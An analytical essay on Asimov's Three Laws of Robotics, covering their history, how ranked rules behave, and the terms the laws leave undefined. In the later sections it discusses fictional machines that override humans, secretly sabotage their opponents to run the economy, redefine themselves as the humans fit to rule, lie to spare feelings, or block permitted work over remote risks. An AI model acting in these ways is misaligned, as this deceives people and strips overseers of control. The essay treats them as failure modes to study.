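# Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as a Basis for Machine Behaviour

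## What are the Three Laws, and what did Asimov want them for?

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) devised for the robots in his science fiction. They require a robot to keep people from harm, obey them and protect itself, in that order of importance. Asimov first set out all three in "Runaround", a short story from March 1942, and he was still writing about them more than forty years later. Outside fiction, roboticists, computer scientists and philosophers have usually criticised the laws and occasionally recommended them.

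The laws are short enough to give almost whole:

- **First Law.** A robot "may not injure a human being", and it may not "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The second half is the inaction clause.
- **Second Law.** A robot must obey the orders that people give it, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
- **Third Law.** A robot "must protect its own existence", so far as this conflicts with neither of the other two.

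The Second and Third Laws each include an exception for the laws that override them, so the ranking is part of the wording. In the 1980s Asimov added the Zeroth Law, under which a robot "may not harm humanity" through action or inaction. It overrides the other three, so even the First Law gained an exception. The number zero preserves the pattern of lower-numbered laws overriding higher-numbered ones.

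### From "Robbie" to the Zeroth Law

In *The Complete Robot*, his 1982 collection of robot stories, Asimov says he began the first one on 10 June 1939. This was "Robbie", about a robot nursemaid and the little girl who loves it. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*, turned it down because it was too close to a Lester del Rey story he had already printed. Frederik Pohl published it in *Super Science Stories* in September 1940 as "Strange Playfellow", a title Asimov hated.

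Neither that version of "Robbie" nor "Reason" (1941) mentioned any laws. Asimov assumed that robots would have some kind of safeguard. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* records that the First Law appeared by itself in "Liar!", in May 1941. The other two joined it ten months later in "Runaround", in which a robot circles between an order and a danger. Asimov also coined the word "robotics" in these early stories. He thought the word already existed and learned only later that he had invented it.

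Asimov and Campbell each credited the other with the laws. Asimov traced them to a conversation between the two men on 23 December 1940, while Campbell held that Asimov already had the laws in his head and only needed to state them. A mutual friend, the writer Randall Garrett, suggested that they had created the laws together, and Asimov enthusiastically adopted this explanation.

In one account of the conversation, reproduced on the reading site 1000Kitap, Campbell lists three rules: robots cannot harm people, they must obey without doing harm, and they must protect themselves without doing harm or disobeying. If the account is accurate, the rules were ranked from the beginning, but the clause forbidding harm through inaction was added later. Asimov traced that clause to "The Latest Decalogue" by the Victorian poet Arthur Hugh Clough. In the poem, Clough mocks people who keep the commandment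 against killing but see no need to go out of their way to keep anyone alive.

In 1950 Asimov collected nine of the stories as *I, Robot*. According to the reference entry *I, Robot*, he picked those he thought best and joined them with a frame story about Susan Calvin, an expert on robots at the fictional firm U.S. Robots and Mechanical Men. He dedicated the book to Campbell, "who godfathered the robots". He also revised "Robbie" and "Reason" so that both acknowledged the laws. Most readers have met the stories in these revised versions, which make the laws look older than they are.

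The Zeroth Law took much longer to develop. Calvin voices the idea in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*. In 1956 Jacques Brécard, translating the novel *The Caves of Steel* into French, had a character think that a robot might harm a person if it could prove that humanity would benefit in the end, which goes further than Asimov's English. Asimov made the law explicit only in *Robots and Empire* (1985), where the robot R. Daneel Olivaw names it. From then on a robot could in principle injure one person for the good of humanity, if it could work out what was good for humanity.

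### Safe machines and unsafe plots

In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Asimov recalls that by his late teens he had sorted robot stories into two kinds. Most were about menacing robots and had begun to bore him. A smaller number, which charmed him, were about lovable robots that cruel people mistreated.

The menace plot was already old. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) had linked the artificial man to the dangers of science. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which made the word "robot" famous, manufactured workers rebel and wipe out humanity. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, the information technology consultant Roger Clarke (1993) quotes Asimov's complaint about this "dull hundred-times-told tale", in which robots exist only to destroy their makers. Asimov disliked the moral. He granted that knowledge has its dangers, but he did not accept that people should therefore give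 it up.

Asimov intended "Robbie" to be a charming story, but he says that while writing it he began to see, dimly, a robot as an industrial product. Matter-of-fact engineers would give it safety features, so it would not be a menace, and build it for a particular job, so there would be no reason to pity it. His robots were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". *A Question of Responsibility*, an article in *AI Magazine*, likewise presents the laws as three engineering safeguards in each robot's artificial brain.

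The idea had some effect on engineering. Joseph Engelberger, who founded the robot manufacturer Unimation in the late 1950s, said his interest began when he read Asimov's stories as a physics student in the 1940s. Asimov also reports that people in artificial intelligence sometimes told him the laws would serve as a good guide. This is evidence that the laws were appealing, but not that anyone had made them work. Asimov admits that the factory robots he was describing in 1982 were nowhere near as intelligent as his fictional ones.

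Asimov also needed the laws to supply plots, and a safety feature that never fails makes a poor story. By his own account, he wanted in those years to sell to the magazines, help pay his college tuition and see his name in print. The laws had "just enough ambiguity", in a remark that Clarke quotes, to produce the conflicts that new stories required, and Asimov was relieved that he could always find another angle in their 61 words. In a typical story, a robot behaves strangely, and the human characters have to work out which reading of the laws, or which conflict between them, explains the behaviour.

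These aims conflict, because a safeguard should have as few gaps as possible, but a writer needs some gaps to get thirty stories out of it. Clarke takes certain inconsistencies in the fiction as a sign that the laws were primarily a literary device. Asimov was relaxed about the inconsistencies. He points out that "Sally", a story about cars with robot brains, has no hint of the Three Laws and more than a hint of the old menace, and he asks who was going to stop him.

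The double purpose also limits what anyone can infer from the stories. Asimov chose cases in which the laws misfire because he could not have sold a story about a robot that did its job without incident. The stories therefore show that certain failures are conceivable, but not how often a real machine would run into them. Clarke respects this limit by reading the stories as a thought experiment about a design, an exercise from which a designer wants a list of conceivable failures.

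### The laws of a knife

Late in his career, Asimov made a larger claim for the laws, that they applied to every tool people use. He made it in *Isaac Asimov And The Three Laws* (1981), a November guest commentary for the home-computer magazine COMPUTE!. He wrote that people quoted the laws so seriously that he was sometimes tempted to admire his own foresight at 21, but then reminded himself that this was nonsense. The laws were obvious, he wrote, and everybody half knew them already. He had merely been the one to put them into brief sentences.

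His example is a knife. It has a handle so that it is safe to use, and an edge as sharp as safety allows so that it does its job. To make it last, the maker chooses a tough material that keeps its edge and does not snap, provided that this does not make the knife less safe or effective. Safety, effectiveness and durability correspond, in that order, to the Laws on harm, obedience and self-preservation. Asimov then extends the scheme to the Constitution of the United States, which its framers wanted to be safe against tyranny, responsive to the people's needs and durable through amendment. He also applies it to a person's diet, exercise and job.

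Asimov used this reasoning to answer people who asked whether the laws would ever govern real robots. He said yes, because they were "the only way in which rational human beings can deal with robots", but added that human beings, sadly, are not always rational.

The comparison explains well why the laws feel like common sense, but it is a weaker argument for building them into a machine, because several parts of the laws have no counterpart in a knife. A knife's handle protects the person holding it, whereas the First Law protects everyone, including anyone that person might cut. Nobody expects a knife to prevent accidents, so the comparison doesn't cover the inaction clause. Obedience also requires more than effectiveness, because a robot, unlike a knife, can misunderstand what its owner wants.

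The most important difference between a knife and a robot of the kind Asimov had in mind is that the robot makes choices. A knife's maker weighs safety against sharpness once, when giving it a handle and an edge. Asimov was answering a question about robots versatile enough "to choose among different courses of behavior", and such a robot would have to do the weighing itself, in situations its makers never saw. The knife still shows that a tool can meet all three of Asimov's requirements without containing any rules.

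### Rules, objectives and emergent behaviour

People still seriously propose using the laws. On 15 September 2026, during a public argument over whether AI might destroy humanity, the technology investor Tyler Winklevoss wrote that Asimov had settled the matter in the 1940s and that AI companies could "hardcode" his laws into their models immediately. Novak replied in *Noted Brain Genius Tyler Winklevoss Thinks Isaac Asimov Already Solved the AI* (2026) that an AI agent that emptied people's bank accounts might not count as having injured anyone, and that "Runaround" is about how hard simple rules are to follow. In May, Open Forum's *Could Asimov’s laws avoid an AI Chernobyl?* (2026) had treated the laws as an interesting early attempt at regulation. In August, Alan Finkel proposed three laws for AI, modelled on Asimov's, in the *Guardian*, according to AInauten News' *One of science fiction’s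 greatest writers warned us* (2026).

The word "hardcode" fits Asimov's fiction. His characters explain that the English sentences are only a translation of mathematical structures in a robot's "positronic" brain, and in the later stories nobody knows how to build a working brain without those structures. Today's chatbots have no such component. Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) explains that developers train them on huge amounts of text, then adjust them with feedback from people or other AI systems. Some developers add a loose list of principles to shape the learning and a few hard rules for high-risk areas. Cameron Berg, who directs the non-profit institute Reciprocal Research, told the magazine that one cannot simply instruct such a system to be "pro-social" and consider the problem solved, though he thinks developers are getting better at influencing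 its dispositions.

All three of Asimov's laws are rules, which are one of two ways to direct a machine. A rule classifies each action the machine considers as permitted, forbidden or, in some cases, required. The other way is to give the machine an objective, which is a quantity to increase through its actions. The objective assigns each available action *a* a number *U*(*a*), the amount of that quantity the machine expects to result from *a*, and the machine takes the action with the highest number.

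A warehouse robot that meets a worker in an aisle may have a rule that it must stop whenever a person is within two metres. A robot programmed only to deliver as many crates as possible in a day may also stop, because a collision would block the aisle and it would lose an hour of deliveries. A bystander could not tell the two robots apart, even though the second one's program contains nothing about people.

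The rule and the objective lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. If the robot could push the worker aside without losing time, the objective would give it no reason to stop, but the rule would still apply. If the worker is crouching behind a crate, the robot's sensors may not register a person, so the rule wouldn't be triggered, whereas a robot trying to avoid a blocked aisle would brake for any obstacle of that size. A rule therefore depends on its terms picking out the right cases, while an objective depends on its quantity rising and falling with what people care about.

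The crate-counting robot's stopping is emergent behaviour, meaning that nobody programmed it and it results from the robot pursuing an objective in particular surroundings. (Researchers on language models also use "emergent" in a different sense, for abilities that appear as models grow larger.) Behaviour is law-like if it matches what one of the Three Laws would require, whether or not the law is in the machine's program.

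Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put forward the best-known objective of this kind in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). His machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those are and learns about them by watching what people do. Russell concedes, as Nautilus notes, that the approach has its own difficulties. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had already argued in *Moral Machines* (2009) that rules imposed from above and learning from below both have serious flaws, and they recommended combining the two.

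Their division is separate from the one between rules and objectives, since a machine can learn a rule from examples and a programmer can write an objective by hand. A designer can also combine the two by giving a robot an objective and a few rules that limit how the robot pursues it. Russell's objective refers to human beings, but other researchers have looked for law-like behaviour in a quantity called empowerment, which is defined without reference to harm or orders. It measures how much an agent's possible actions can influence what the agent will later perceive.

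## How do the laws rank duties, and what happens when duties collide?

Asimov's First Law prohibits a robot from injuring people or letting them come to harm through inaction. The Second Law requires it to obey orders, and the Third requires it to protect itself, except where doing so would conflict with a higher-ranked law.

The exceptions in the Second and Third Laws settle clear conflicts. A robot refuses an order to hit someone, and it walks into a burning building if its owner tells it to. Most real situations are less clear, because nearly everything a robot does carries a small risk of hurting somebody. If the First Law ruled out every action with any risk, a robot could not cross a room, and the inaction clause might rule out standing still too. A program based on the laws therefore has to compare risks.

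### Strict priority as a procedure

Suppose a robot can give three numbers to each action *a* open to it: the risk *h*(*a*) that somebody comes to harm, a score *o*(*a*) for how well the action carries out its orders, and its own chance of survival, *s*(*a*). It can then apply the laws in three steps:

1. Keep only the actions with the lowest *h*.
2. Among those, keep only the actions with the highest *o*.
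3. Among those, choose the action with the highest *s*.

Mathematicians call this strict priority lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way. "Azure" comes before "baby", although *z* is the last letter of the alphabet, because second letters matter only between words that share a first letter. Likewise, the robot considers obedience only when two actions carry exactly the same risk of harm, and its own survival only when the actions are also equally obedient. The procedure works for any ranked list, including a list of principles written for a language model.

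The ranking gives sensible results when the risks really are equal. If a robot is ordered to a store room and can take either of two empty corridors, one of which has a wet floor, both routes carry out the order and neither endangers anyone. The robot takes the dry corridor to avoid a fall.

Strict priority causes trouble when the risks are almost equal. Suppose a hospital robot is ordered to take clean towels to a ward. If it uses the ramp, the risk of hurting someone is 0.0010, the towels arrive and the robot survives. If it drives into an empty lift shaft, the risk is 0.0009, but the towels never arrive and the fall destroys the robot. Under strict priority, the robot drives into the shaft, sacrificing the delivery and itself to lower the risk by one chance in ten thousand. It would do the same for one in a billion. A more urgent order or a more expensive robot would make no difference,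 since neither affects step 1.

Exact ties are also rare, because a robot that estimates risks from sensor readings will hardly ever get the same number twice. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, describe this problem for the three ranked measures they propose in place of the laws. They expect the top measure to differ at least slightly between actions, so a robot under strict priority would maximise that measure and never consider the other two.

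Salge and Polani also test the original laws on an extreme case. A robot can either scratch one person or let every robot on Earth, all of them peaceful, be destroyed. Read strictly, the laws forbid the scratch. Salge and Polani suggest that some harms must be small enough to accept in such an exchange.

A defender of the laws could reply that people would suffer from the loss of the robots. Salge and Polani point out that fewer machines would be left to protect people, so a robot that counted future injuries might judge the scratch to be the lesser harm. That is the right answer in this case, but the robot still decides by the First Law alone. It gives no weight to the work the robots would have done under the Second Law, except where somebody would come to harm without it.

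Strict priority may not suit the person it protects. In a computer game that Salge and Polani discuss, enemies threatened both the player and a computer-controlled companion. The companion's program did not rank its aims strictly, so it escaped its own death first, while the player took minor damage, and then dealt with the threat to the player. This violates the ranking of the laws, but a player might gladly lose one life point to keep an ally. The player benefits only if the companion correctly predicts that a single shot will do the player no serious damage.

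### Ignoring small differences

The obvious repair is to ignore differences that are too small to matter. Suppose the robot treats two risks as equal unless they differ by more than 0.001. The towels now arrive, because 0.0010 and 0.0009 count as equal and the robot goes on to compare obedience. The same tolerance fails, however, with these three options:

| Option | Risk of harm | Obedience |
|---|---|---|
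| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.0008 | 2 |
| C | 0.0016 | 3 |

B beats A, because their risks differ by only 0.0008 and B is more obedient. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because their risks differ by 0.0016, which is too much to ignore, and A is safer. Every option therefore loses to one of the others.

The robot's choice now depends on which two options it compares first. If it compares A with B and then the winner with C, it chooses C. If it starts with B and C, it chooses A, and if it starts with A and C, it chooses B. The order in which a programmer happened to list the options would decide how much risk people face.

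Small differences can also add up. Suppose an owner makes a series of requests, each adding 0.0008 to the risk of harm, and the robot compares each request only with the one before. After a hundred requests the risk has risen by 0.08, although no single increase was large enough to make the robot refuse.

Psychologists and economists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) illustrates it with an employer who considers intelligence far more important than experience, but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. If two candidates' scores differ by less than three points, the employer treats them as equally bright and hires the more experienced one. This is a reasonable way to handle unreliable measurements, including a robot's estimates of risk. But with three candidates, the rule can produce circular preferences.

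Tversky also looked for such circles in people. He offered Harvard students pairs of gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. He concentrated on eight students whose choices in a preliminary session suggested the pattern. Six of them made circular choices, and for five the result was statistically significant. They tended to take the larger prize when the odds were close and the better odds when the gap was wide. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders his data and more than 20 other studies, and argues that unambiguous evidence of circular preferences in people is still lacking. A robot that followed the rule exactly would necessarily make circular choices, however that dispute is resolved.

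Tversky's rule compares options in pairs, and Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, generalise it into a full model of choice. A simple way to apply a tolerance to a whole set is to keep every option within 0.001 of the safest and then take the most obedient. From A, B and C, the robot keeps A and B and chooses B. If A, which the robot has already rejected, becomes unavailable, B is the safest option left. C is within 0.001 of B, so the robot switches to C and takes a greater risk.

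Rounding every risk to the nearest 0.001 avoids both problems, because an option's rounded risk stays the same whatever the alternatives are. But risks of 0.00149 and 0.00151 round to 0.001 and 0.002, so a difference of 0.00002 can send the robot back down the lift shaft. A weighted sum of the three quantities, which Salge and Polani consider for their own measures, avoids circular rankings and sudden jumps, but somebody has to decide how much harm to humans is acceptable to save a robot.

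### The balance in "Runaround"

In *Runaround*, Asimov (1942) described the laws as acting like forces of varying strength, rather than as a list of steps that a robot works through. Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun. Donovan sends a robot, Speedy, to a selenium pool 17 miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not returned, and Donovan's map shows the robot circling the pool.

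Powell explains Speedy's behaviour by the "potential" that each law sets up in the robot's brain. The stronger potential prevails. Donovan gave his order casually, so the Second Law's potential was weak. Speedy is "as expensive as a battleship", so its makers had strengthened the Third Law. Near the pool, volcanic gas containing carbon monoxide attacks the iron in the robot's body, and the danger grows as Speedy gets closer.

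Asimov gives no formula, but a simple one reproduces the behaviour. Let the order pull Speedy towards the pool with a constant force *c*, and let the Third Law push it away with a force *k*/*d*², where *d* is the distance from the pool. The two forces balance when *k*/*d*² = *c*, which gives

*d* = √(*k*/*c*).

If *k* = 400 and *c* = 1, the push and the order balance at a distance of 20, in arbitrary units. At a distance of 40 the push falls to 0.25, so the order draws Speedy in. At 10 the push is 4 and drives it back. Neither force acts sideways, so Speedy can run round the pool at a distance of 20. An order four times as strong (*c* = 4) would halve the distance to 10, but Speedy would still circle. In this formula the push grows without limit close to the pool, so no order could bring Speedy all the way, although in the story a firm enough order presumably could.

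If the laws were strictly ranked, Speedy would never have started circling. The Second Law would have overridden the Third, however casual the order, and the robot would have gone straight into the gas. In the formula, obedience outweighs self-protection beyond a distance of 20, but the reverse is true closer in. The formula therefore doesn't follow the ranking stated in the laws, at least between the Second and Third.

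Laws that act as forces of varying strength have a clear advantage, because a casual order cannot send a robot worth as much as a battleship to its destruction. But the robot can also settle on a compromise that serves neither law. Speedy stays close to the pool because of the order, but it fetches none of the selenium the engineers need, and the gas keeps corroding it until it limps.

Donovan tries to free Speedy by increasing the danger. The old robots that the two men ride throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat, and Speedy retreats. In the formula, this is like raising *k* from 400 to 900, which moves the balance point from 20 to 30. Once the gas drifts away, the balance point and Speedy both return to their old positions. Powell realises that changing either force only changes where Speedy circles.

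Powell therefore turns to the First Law. He walks so far into the sunlight that he cannot get back alive without Speedy, and calls out that he is dying. The inaction clause now applies, and its potential is stronger than the other two. In the formula, the order pulls Speedy back towards the pool with a force of at most 1, so any steady force above 1 will bring it out to Powell. Speedy carries him to the shade. The old robot Powell rode out on also comes to save him, despite his order to stop. Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium "at all cost", and it returns in 42 minutes.

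### What the inaction clause adds

If the First Law had only forbidden robots to injure people, Speedy could have gone on circling while Powell died. A robot could always satisfy such a law by standing still. Under the inaction clause, a robot must compare the risks of standing still with those of its other options, and may have to act when nobody has asked it to.

"Little Lost Robot" (1947), one of the stories in *I, Robot*, shows what happens when a manufacturer removes the clause. At a research base in space, people sometimes work briefly in gamma radiation too weak to hurt them. Robots keep rushing in to drag them out, and stronger fields destroy the robots' brains before they reach anyone. When the staff explain that a person can safely stay for half an hour, the robots answer that he might forget and stay for an hour. The staff firmly order them to keep out, but obedience falls under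 the Second Law and the robots' own survival under the Third, so a remote risk to people outweighs both, as it does with the lift shaft.

The base therefore obtains a few robots whose First Law forbids them to harm people but not to let people come to harm through inaction. These robots no longer interfere, but the robot expert Susan Calvin finds a loophole. A robot could drop a heavy weight over someone, knowing that it was quick enough to catch it. This would not break the shortened law, because the robot could still prevent the injury. It could then change its mind and let the weight fall, which the shortened law also allows. A rule applied to whole plans would stop a robot that intended from the start to let the weight fall, but not one that changed its mind halfway.

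When an angry technician tells one of these robots to lose itself, it hides among 62 ordinary robots of the same model. Calvin uses the ranking of the laws to look for it. She arranges for a weight to fall towards a man and places cables between him and the robots, which believe that touching the cables would kill them. The ordinary robots should still run to save him, because the First Law outranks the Third. The modified robot has no duty to rescue him and no orders, so the Third Law should keep it in its seat.

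None of the 63 robots moves. The night before, one of them had suggested that they would die before reaching the man and that he would die anyway, and the others found this reasonable. Their argument is consistent with a strict ranking of the three laws. If the man will die whatever a robot does, running and sitting still carry the same risk of harm under the First Law. There is no order to obey under the Second, so the robot protects itself under the Third. The robots add that by surviving they might save somebody else one day, which would make sitting still the better choice even under the First Law. The inaction clause therefore requires a rescue attempt only if the robot expects it to reduce harm, and a persuasive speaker can change that expectation.

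The inaction clause can also conflict with the ban on injuring people, and the wording does not rank one above the other. Suppose a robot can save a man from a falling beam only by shoving him hard enough to break his arm. If the robot compares amounts of harm, it shoves him. If it treats both halves of the law as absolute, shoving him and doing nothing are both forbidden.

In "Liar!", Calvin traps a mind-reading robot in this way. Two scientists want the answer to a question, but getting it from a machine would hurt their pride, so they will suffer whether the robot answers or not. Calvin repeats the dilemma until the robot collapses. A robot that followed the three steps would choose the less hurtful option or, if both hurt equally, do as it was told.

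### Other orders

Asimov's ranking of the three laws is one of six possible rankings, and the cartoonist Randall Munroe has drawn the consequences of each. Three questions are enough to tell them apart. The answers in the table below assume that a higher law always overrides a lower one, and the last column also assumes that the robot has been given no orders.

| Ranking, highest first | Injures someone if ordered to? | Enters danger if ordered to? | Sacrifices itself to save someone? |
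|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, obedience, survival (Asimov) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harm, survival, obedience | No | No | Yes |
| Obedience, harm, survival | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obedience, survival, harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Survival, harm, obedience | No | No | No |
| Survival, obedience, harm | Yes | No | No |

A robot that ranked obedience above avoiding harm to people would be a weapon for anyone who could give it orders, and one that ranked its own survival above avoiding harm might injure people without orders, for example if someone tried to destroy it. Swapping only the Second and Third Laws keeps people as safe from the robot as before but makes it much less useful, since it would refuse to enter a mine or put out a fire unless someone was in danger. Speedy behaves like such a robot whenever it is inside its circle.

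Putting obedience first would have solved the gamma ray problem, because the robots would have stayed out when the staff told them to, but it would also have let the staff order them to kill.

A narrower change would split the First Law and move only the inaction clause, giving this ranking: do not injure people, obey them, prevent harm to them, protect yourself. Robots with this ranking would keep out of the radiation on command. They would still have to catch a weight they had dropped, unless someone had ordered them not to, and they would still refuse to attack anyone. But an owner could order them to stand by while somebody drowned.

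## What do the laws leave undefined?

The procedure for ranking actions begins with the risk that someone comes to harm. To estimate that risk, a robot needs definitions of what harm is, who counts as a person and how far ahead to look. The Three Laws define none of these. They also do not specify how much a robot must find out before it acts, or whose orders it should follow when people disagree. The laws are therefore underspecified, meaning that their wording does not settle what they require in some cases that can arise.

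### Harm

The mind-reading robot in "Liar!" counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they hope to hear, whether or not it is true. It tells Calvin that the colleague she secretly loves returns her feelings, although he is about to marry someone else. When she learns the truth, it hurts her far more than an honest answer would have.

The First Law does not define harm, so a robot could take it to include hurt feelings. Clarke quotes a later novel, *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), in which even repelling a friendly gesture counts as an injury. If a manufacturer limited harm to bodily injury, the First Law would let a robot drive someone to despair with insults. If the manufacturer counted every hurt feeling as harm, a robot could hardly deliver bad news.

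Harms also differ in severity, and the First Law gives no scale for comparing them. Suppose a robot can carry a patient along a bumpy route, with a 2% risk of a bruise, or a smooth one, with a 1% risk of a fatal fall. A robot that compares only the chances of harm will take the smooth route. To choose sensibly, it has to multiply each chance by a score for severity. If a bruise scores 1 and a death 100,000, the result is 0.02 for the bumpy route and 1,000 for the smooth one, so the robot takes the bumpy route. The law doesn't include these scores, so a programmer has to choose them.

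Lee McCauley, a robotics researcher at the University of Memphis, asked colleagues in the mid-2000s whether engineers could implement the laws, and published five of their emails in *The 3 Laws of Robotics*. James Kuffner of Carnegie Mellon University asked how anyone would encode "come to harm" in a computer, which deals only with logic and numbers. Aaron Sloman of the University of Birmingham observed that whether an act counts as harm can depend on who does it. A parent who forcibly restrains a child from doing something dangerous is behaving well, but people might object if a stranger did the same. McCauley called the replies unscientific, and five emails are too few to represent the field, but they came from people who built or studied such machines.

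Salge and Polani explain that "harm" is hard to connect to what a robot perceives because its sensors differ radically from human senses. A gripper, for example, may register the same force of 40 newtons whether it is holding a suitcase or a child's wrist. Nothing in that reading corresponds to pain, so the robot cannot simply check its sensors for harm and avoid it.

Salge and Polani add that a human-level command of language would not be enough, because people still argue in court about what constitutes harm. Since they wrote in 2017, language models have learned to discuss harm fluently, and some can describe what a camera shows. This makes it easier to connect the word "harm" to real situations, but the word is still ambiguous.

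### Human beings and their orders

In *Robots and Empire*, the robots of the planet Solaria have the First Law, but their makers have taught them that only people with a Solarian accent are human. They can therefore kill anyone else without breaking the First Law. Two other robots, Daneel and Giskard, realise that whoever writes the definitions controls how the laws apply. They settle on a broader definition, under which every member of *Homo sapiens* is human.

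A robot still has to apply such a definition to what it sees. Clarke notes that one robot in the novel reacts too slowly to a second robot because the second looks human. In one of the University of Memphis emails, Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College wrote that recognising a person was the easiest concept the laws require and that most robots could not do even that. Software that detects pedestrians is now common in cars, but it would not have helped on Solaria, where the robots could see people and applied the wrong test of who was human.

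The Second Law also doesn't distinguish between the human beings who give orders. Clarke points out that a robot's owner has no more authority under the laws than a passer-by. The owner can tell the robot to ignore strangers, but a stranger can cancel that instruction. An intruder might disable a robot guard by ordering it to do nothing until called.

The laws don't define "human being", a problem Asimov took up in "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974). A manufacturer wants robots that can decide how much weight to give an order from a child, a criminal or a well-meaning person who doesn't understand the consequences. Its engineers develop robots that judge people by mind, character and knowledge rather than outward form. Two of these robots, George Nine and George Ten, judge each other by these criteria and conclude that they are the human beings best fitted to give orders. The story ends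 with them waiting for the day when robots like them will rule the Earth.

The engineers wanted to define authority, but their test also changed the robots' definition of a human being. The robots still follow the laws, but they now regard themselves as the people the laws protect.

Even when a robot knows whom to obey, it may not know what the person wants. In "Risk" (1955), a man orders a robot to pull a control bar towards itself "firmly". The robot is much stronger than a man and bends the bar, which ruins the controls of an experimental spacecraft.

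### What the robot knows

In the murder mystery *The Naked Sun* (1957), the detective Elijah Baley shows how someone could use robots to poison a victim. The murderer has one robot mix a chemical into some milk and a second robot take the glass to the victim. The victim dies without either robot knowingly causing harm, because the first doesn't know that anyone will drink the milk and the second doesn't know what is in it.

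Baley complains that roboticists leave crucial words out of the First Law. His version covers only injuries that a robot causes "to its knowledge" and harm that it "knowingly" allows. Without that limit, no robot could be sure of obeying the law, since any glass of milk might contain poison. But the limit also lets a murderer divide the killing between two robots, as long as neither knows the other's task.

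A middle course would require robots to make reasonable enquiries. The robot with the chemical could ask what the chemical was for, and the one with the milk could ask who had handled the glass. But the laws do not specify how suspicious a robot should be, and a household robot that investigated every drink would be no use as a servant. David Bourne, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, described a similar problem in his email to McCauley. A robot should look for people before it swings its arm, he wrote, but looking is also an action, so the robot would have to check the consequences of looking in turn.

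A manufacturer could also keep robots ignorant on purpose. Baley suggests building a warship with a robot brain and no crew. If nobody told the ship that other vessels carried people, it might assume they were uncrewed too and destroy them without conflict with the First Law.

A robot can be ignorant of the effects of its actions as well as of the facts. In "Lenny" (1958), a man pretends to attack a robot with a defective brain, and the robot brushes his arm aside without knowing that this would break it. Clarke, following the story, does not count this as a breach of the First Law, but a robot that knows so little about human bodies is not safe.

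### How far ahead harm counts

Sloman raised the conflict between short-term and long-term harm with McCauley, and noted that nothing in Asimov's wording resolves it. A visit to the dentist, for example, is harmful over five minutes but beneficial over a year. The inaction clause might require a robot that looks five minutes ahead to take away the drill, and one that looks a year ahead to carry a reluctant patient to the chair.

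In the simplest cases, a robot would act the same way whether it considered only immediate harm or also harm decades away. The robot nursemaid in "Robbie" snatches up a little girl so fast that it knocks the breath out of her, because a tractor would otherwise hit her seconds later. But a robot that considered the following decades would find a reason to interfere with most of what people do, including smoking, climbing and eating badly. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots sworn to guard people from harm protect them from every risk and unhappiness, until the people have nothing left to do.

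A robot that considers only the next few minutes would avoid this, but it would also let someone set out across a desert without water. Someone has to choose a cut-off between these extremes, and the right one probably varies from one decision to another.

Looking further ahead also takes time. A robot that sees a person fall into a river could jump in at once, or first check whether others have fallen in too. Clarke describes the danger as "paralysis by analysis", since the person may drown while the robot calculates. The inaction clause would then be a reason not to think for too long, but a robot cannot know in advance how useful further thought would be.

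### What the Zeroth Law changes

Asimov added the Zeroth Law because a strict reading of the First Law would require a robot to protect a person even if this put everyone else at risk. But the new law, which ranks above the other three, adds another undefined term, "humanity".

According to Clarke, "humanity" can mean either all individual people taken together or something distinct from them, as a nation is distinct from its current citizens. The Zeroth Law adds little under the first meaning, because a robot could already count people under the First Law and save the larger number, as some of Asimov's earlier robots reason. Under the second meaning, the robot needs a theory of what is good for humanity, and people have never agreed on one.

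A human roboticist in *Robots and Empire* objects that nobody can point to humanity or see an injury to it. The telepathic robot Giskard answers that it can sense the hum of mental activity from Earth's whole population, and imagines a similar hum from the entire Galaxy. Such a hum would show that humanity exists, but Giskard still would not know what harms humanity. For example, the hum might grow louder if the population doubled, whether or not people were better off.

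"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) shows what a machine may do with such a theory. Computers called the Machines run the world economy, and human officials notice small errors in their output. Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. They cost some opponents of the Machines their positions, because the Machines have concluded that humanity would suffer without them. The harm to each opponent is slight, but people no longer decide how the economy runs. (Clarke reads the errors differently, as a way of persuading people that the Machines are fallible and still need them.)

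In *Robots and Empire*, the robot Giskard allows a plot that will slowly make the Earth radioactive, because it believes that humanity will flourish if people have to leave and settle the Galaxy. Its uncertainty about whether it is right destroys its brain. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel, who has had thousands of years to consider the question, admits that in practice the robots could never decide what injured humanity.

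The ranking makes this uncertainty dangerous. Suppose a robot estimates that humanity has a 10.0% chance of disaster, and that killing a certain politician would reduce it to 9.9%. Nobody could estimate such a chance to within a tenth of a percentage point, but under strict priority that difference would be enough for the robot to kill the politician and disobey anyone who ordered it to stop.

The Zeroth Law weakens the laws below it by making both the ban on injuring people and the duty to obey them conditional on a forecast of harm to humanity. Clarke concludes that robots under the revised laws would tend to treat people paternalistically. The robots in the novel adopt the new law without being programmed to, because they consider themselves better qualified than anyone else to judge what humanity needs. They realise that people can change the laws by changing definitions, and begin to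 wonder whether robots might do so too.

### Would more laws help?

Clarke also tried to fill the gaps. In the second part of his analysis, published in 1994, he drew up the extra laws that robots in Asimov's fiction seem to follow without anyone stating them. His main additions are:

- **The Meta-Law.** A robot must remain inactive unless the laws govern everything it does. Asimov's robots are supposed to stop working before the First Law can fail, so something in them has to detect the failure.
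- **Orders from other robots.** A robot must obey the robots placed above it, but orders from people come first. Asimov's stories include robot supervisors, and the original laws give them no authority.
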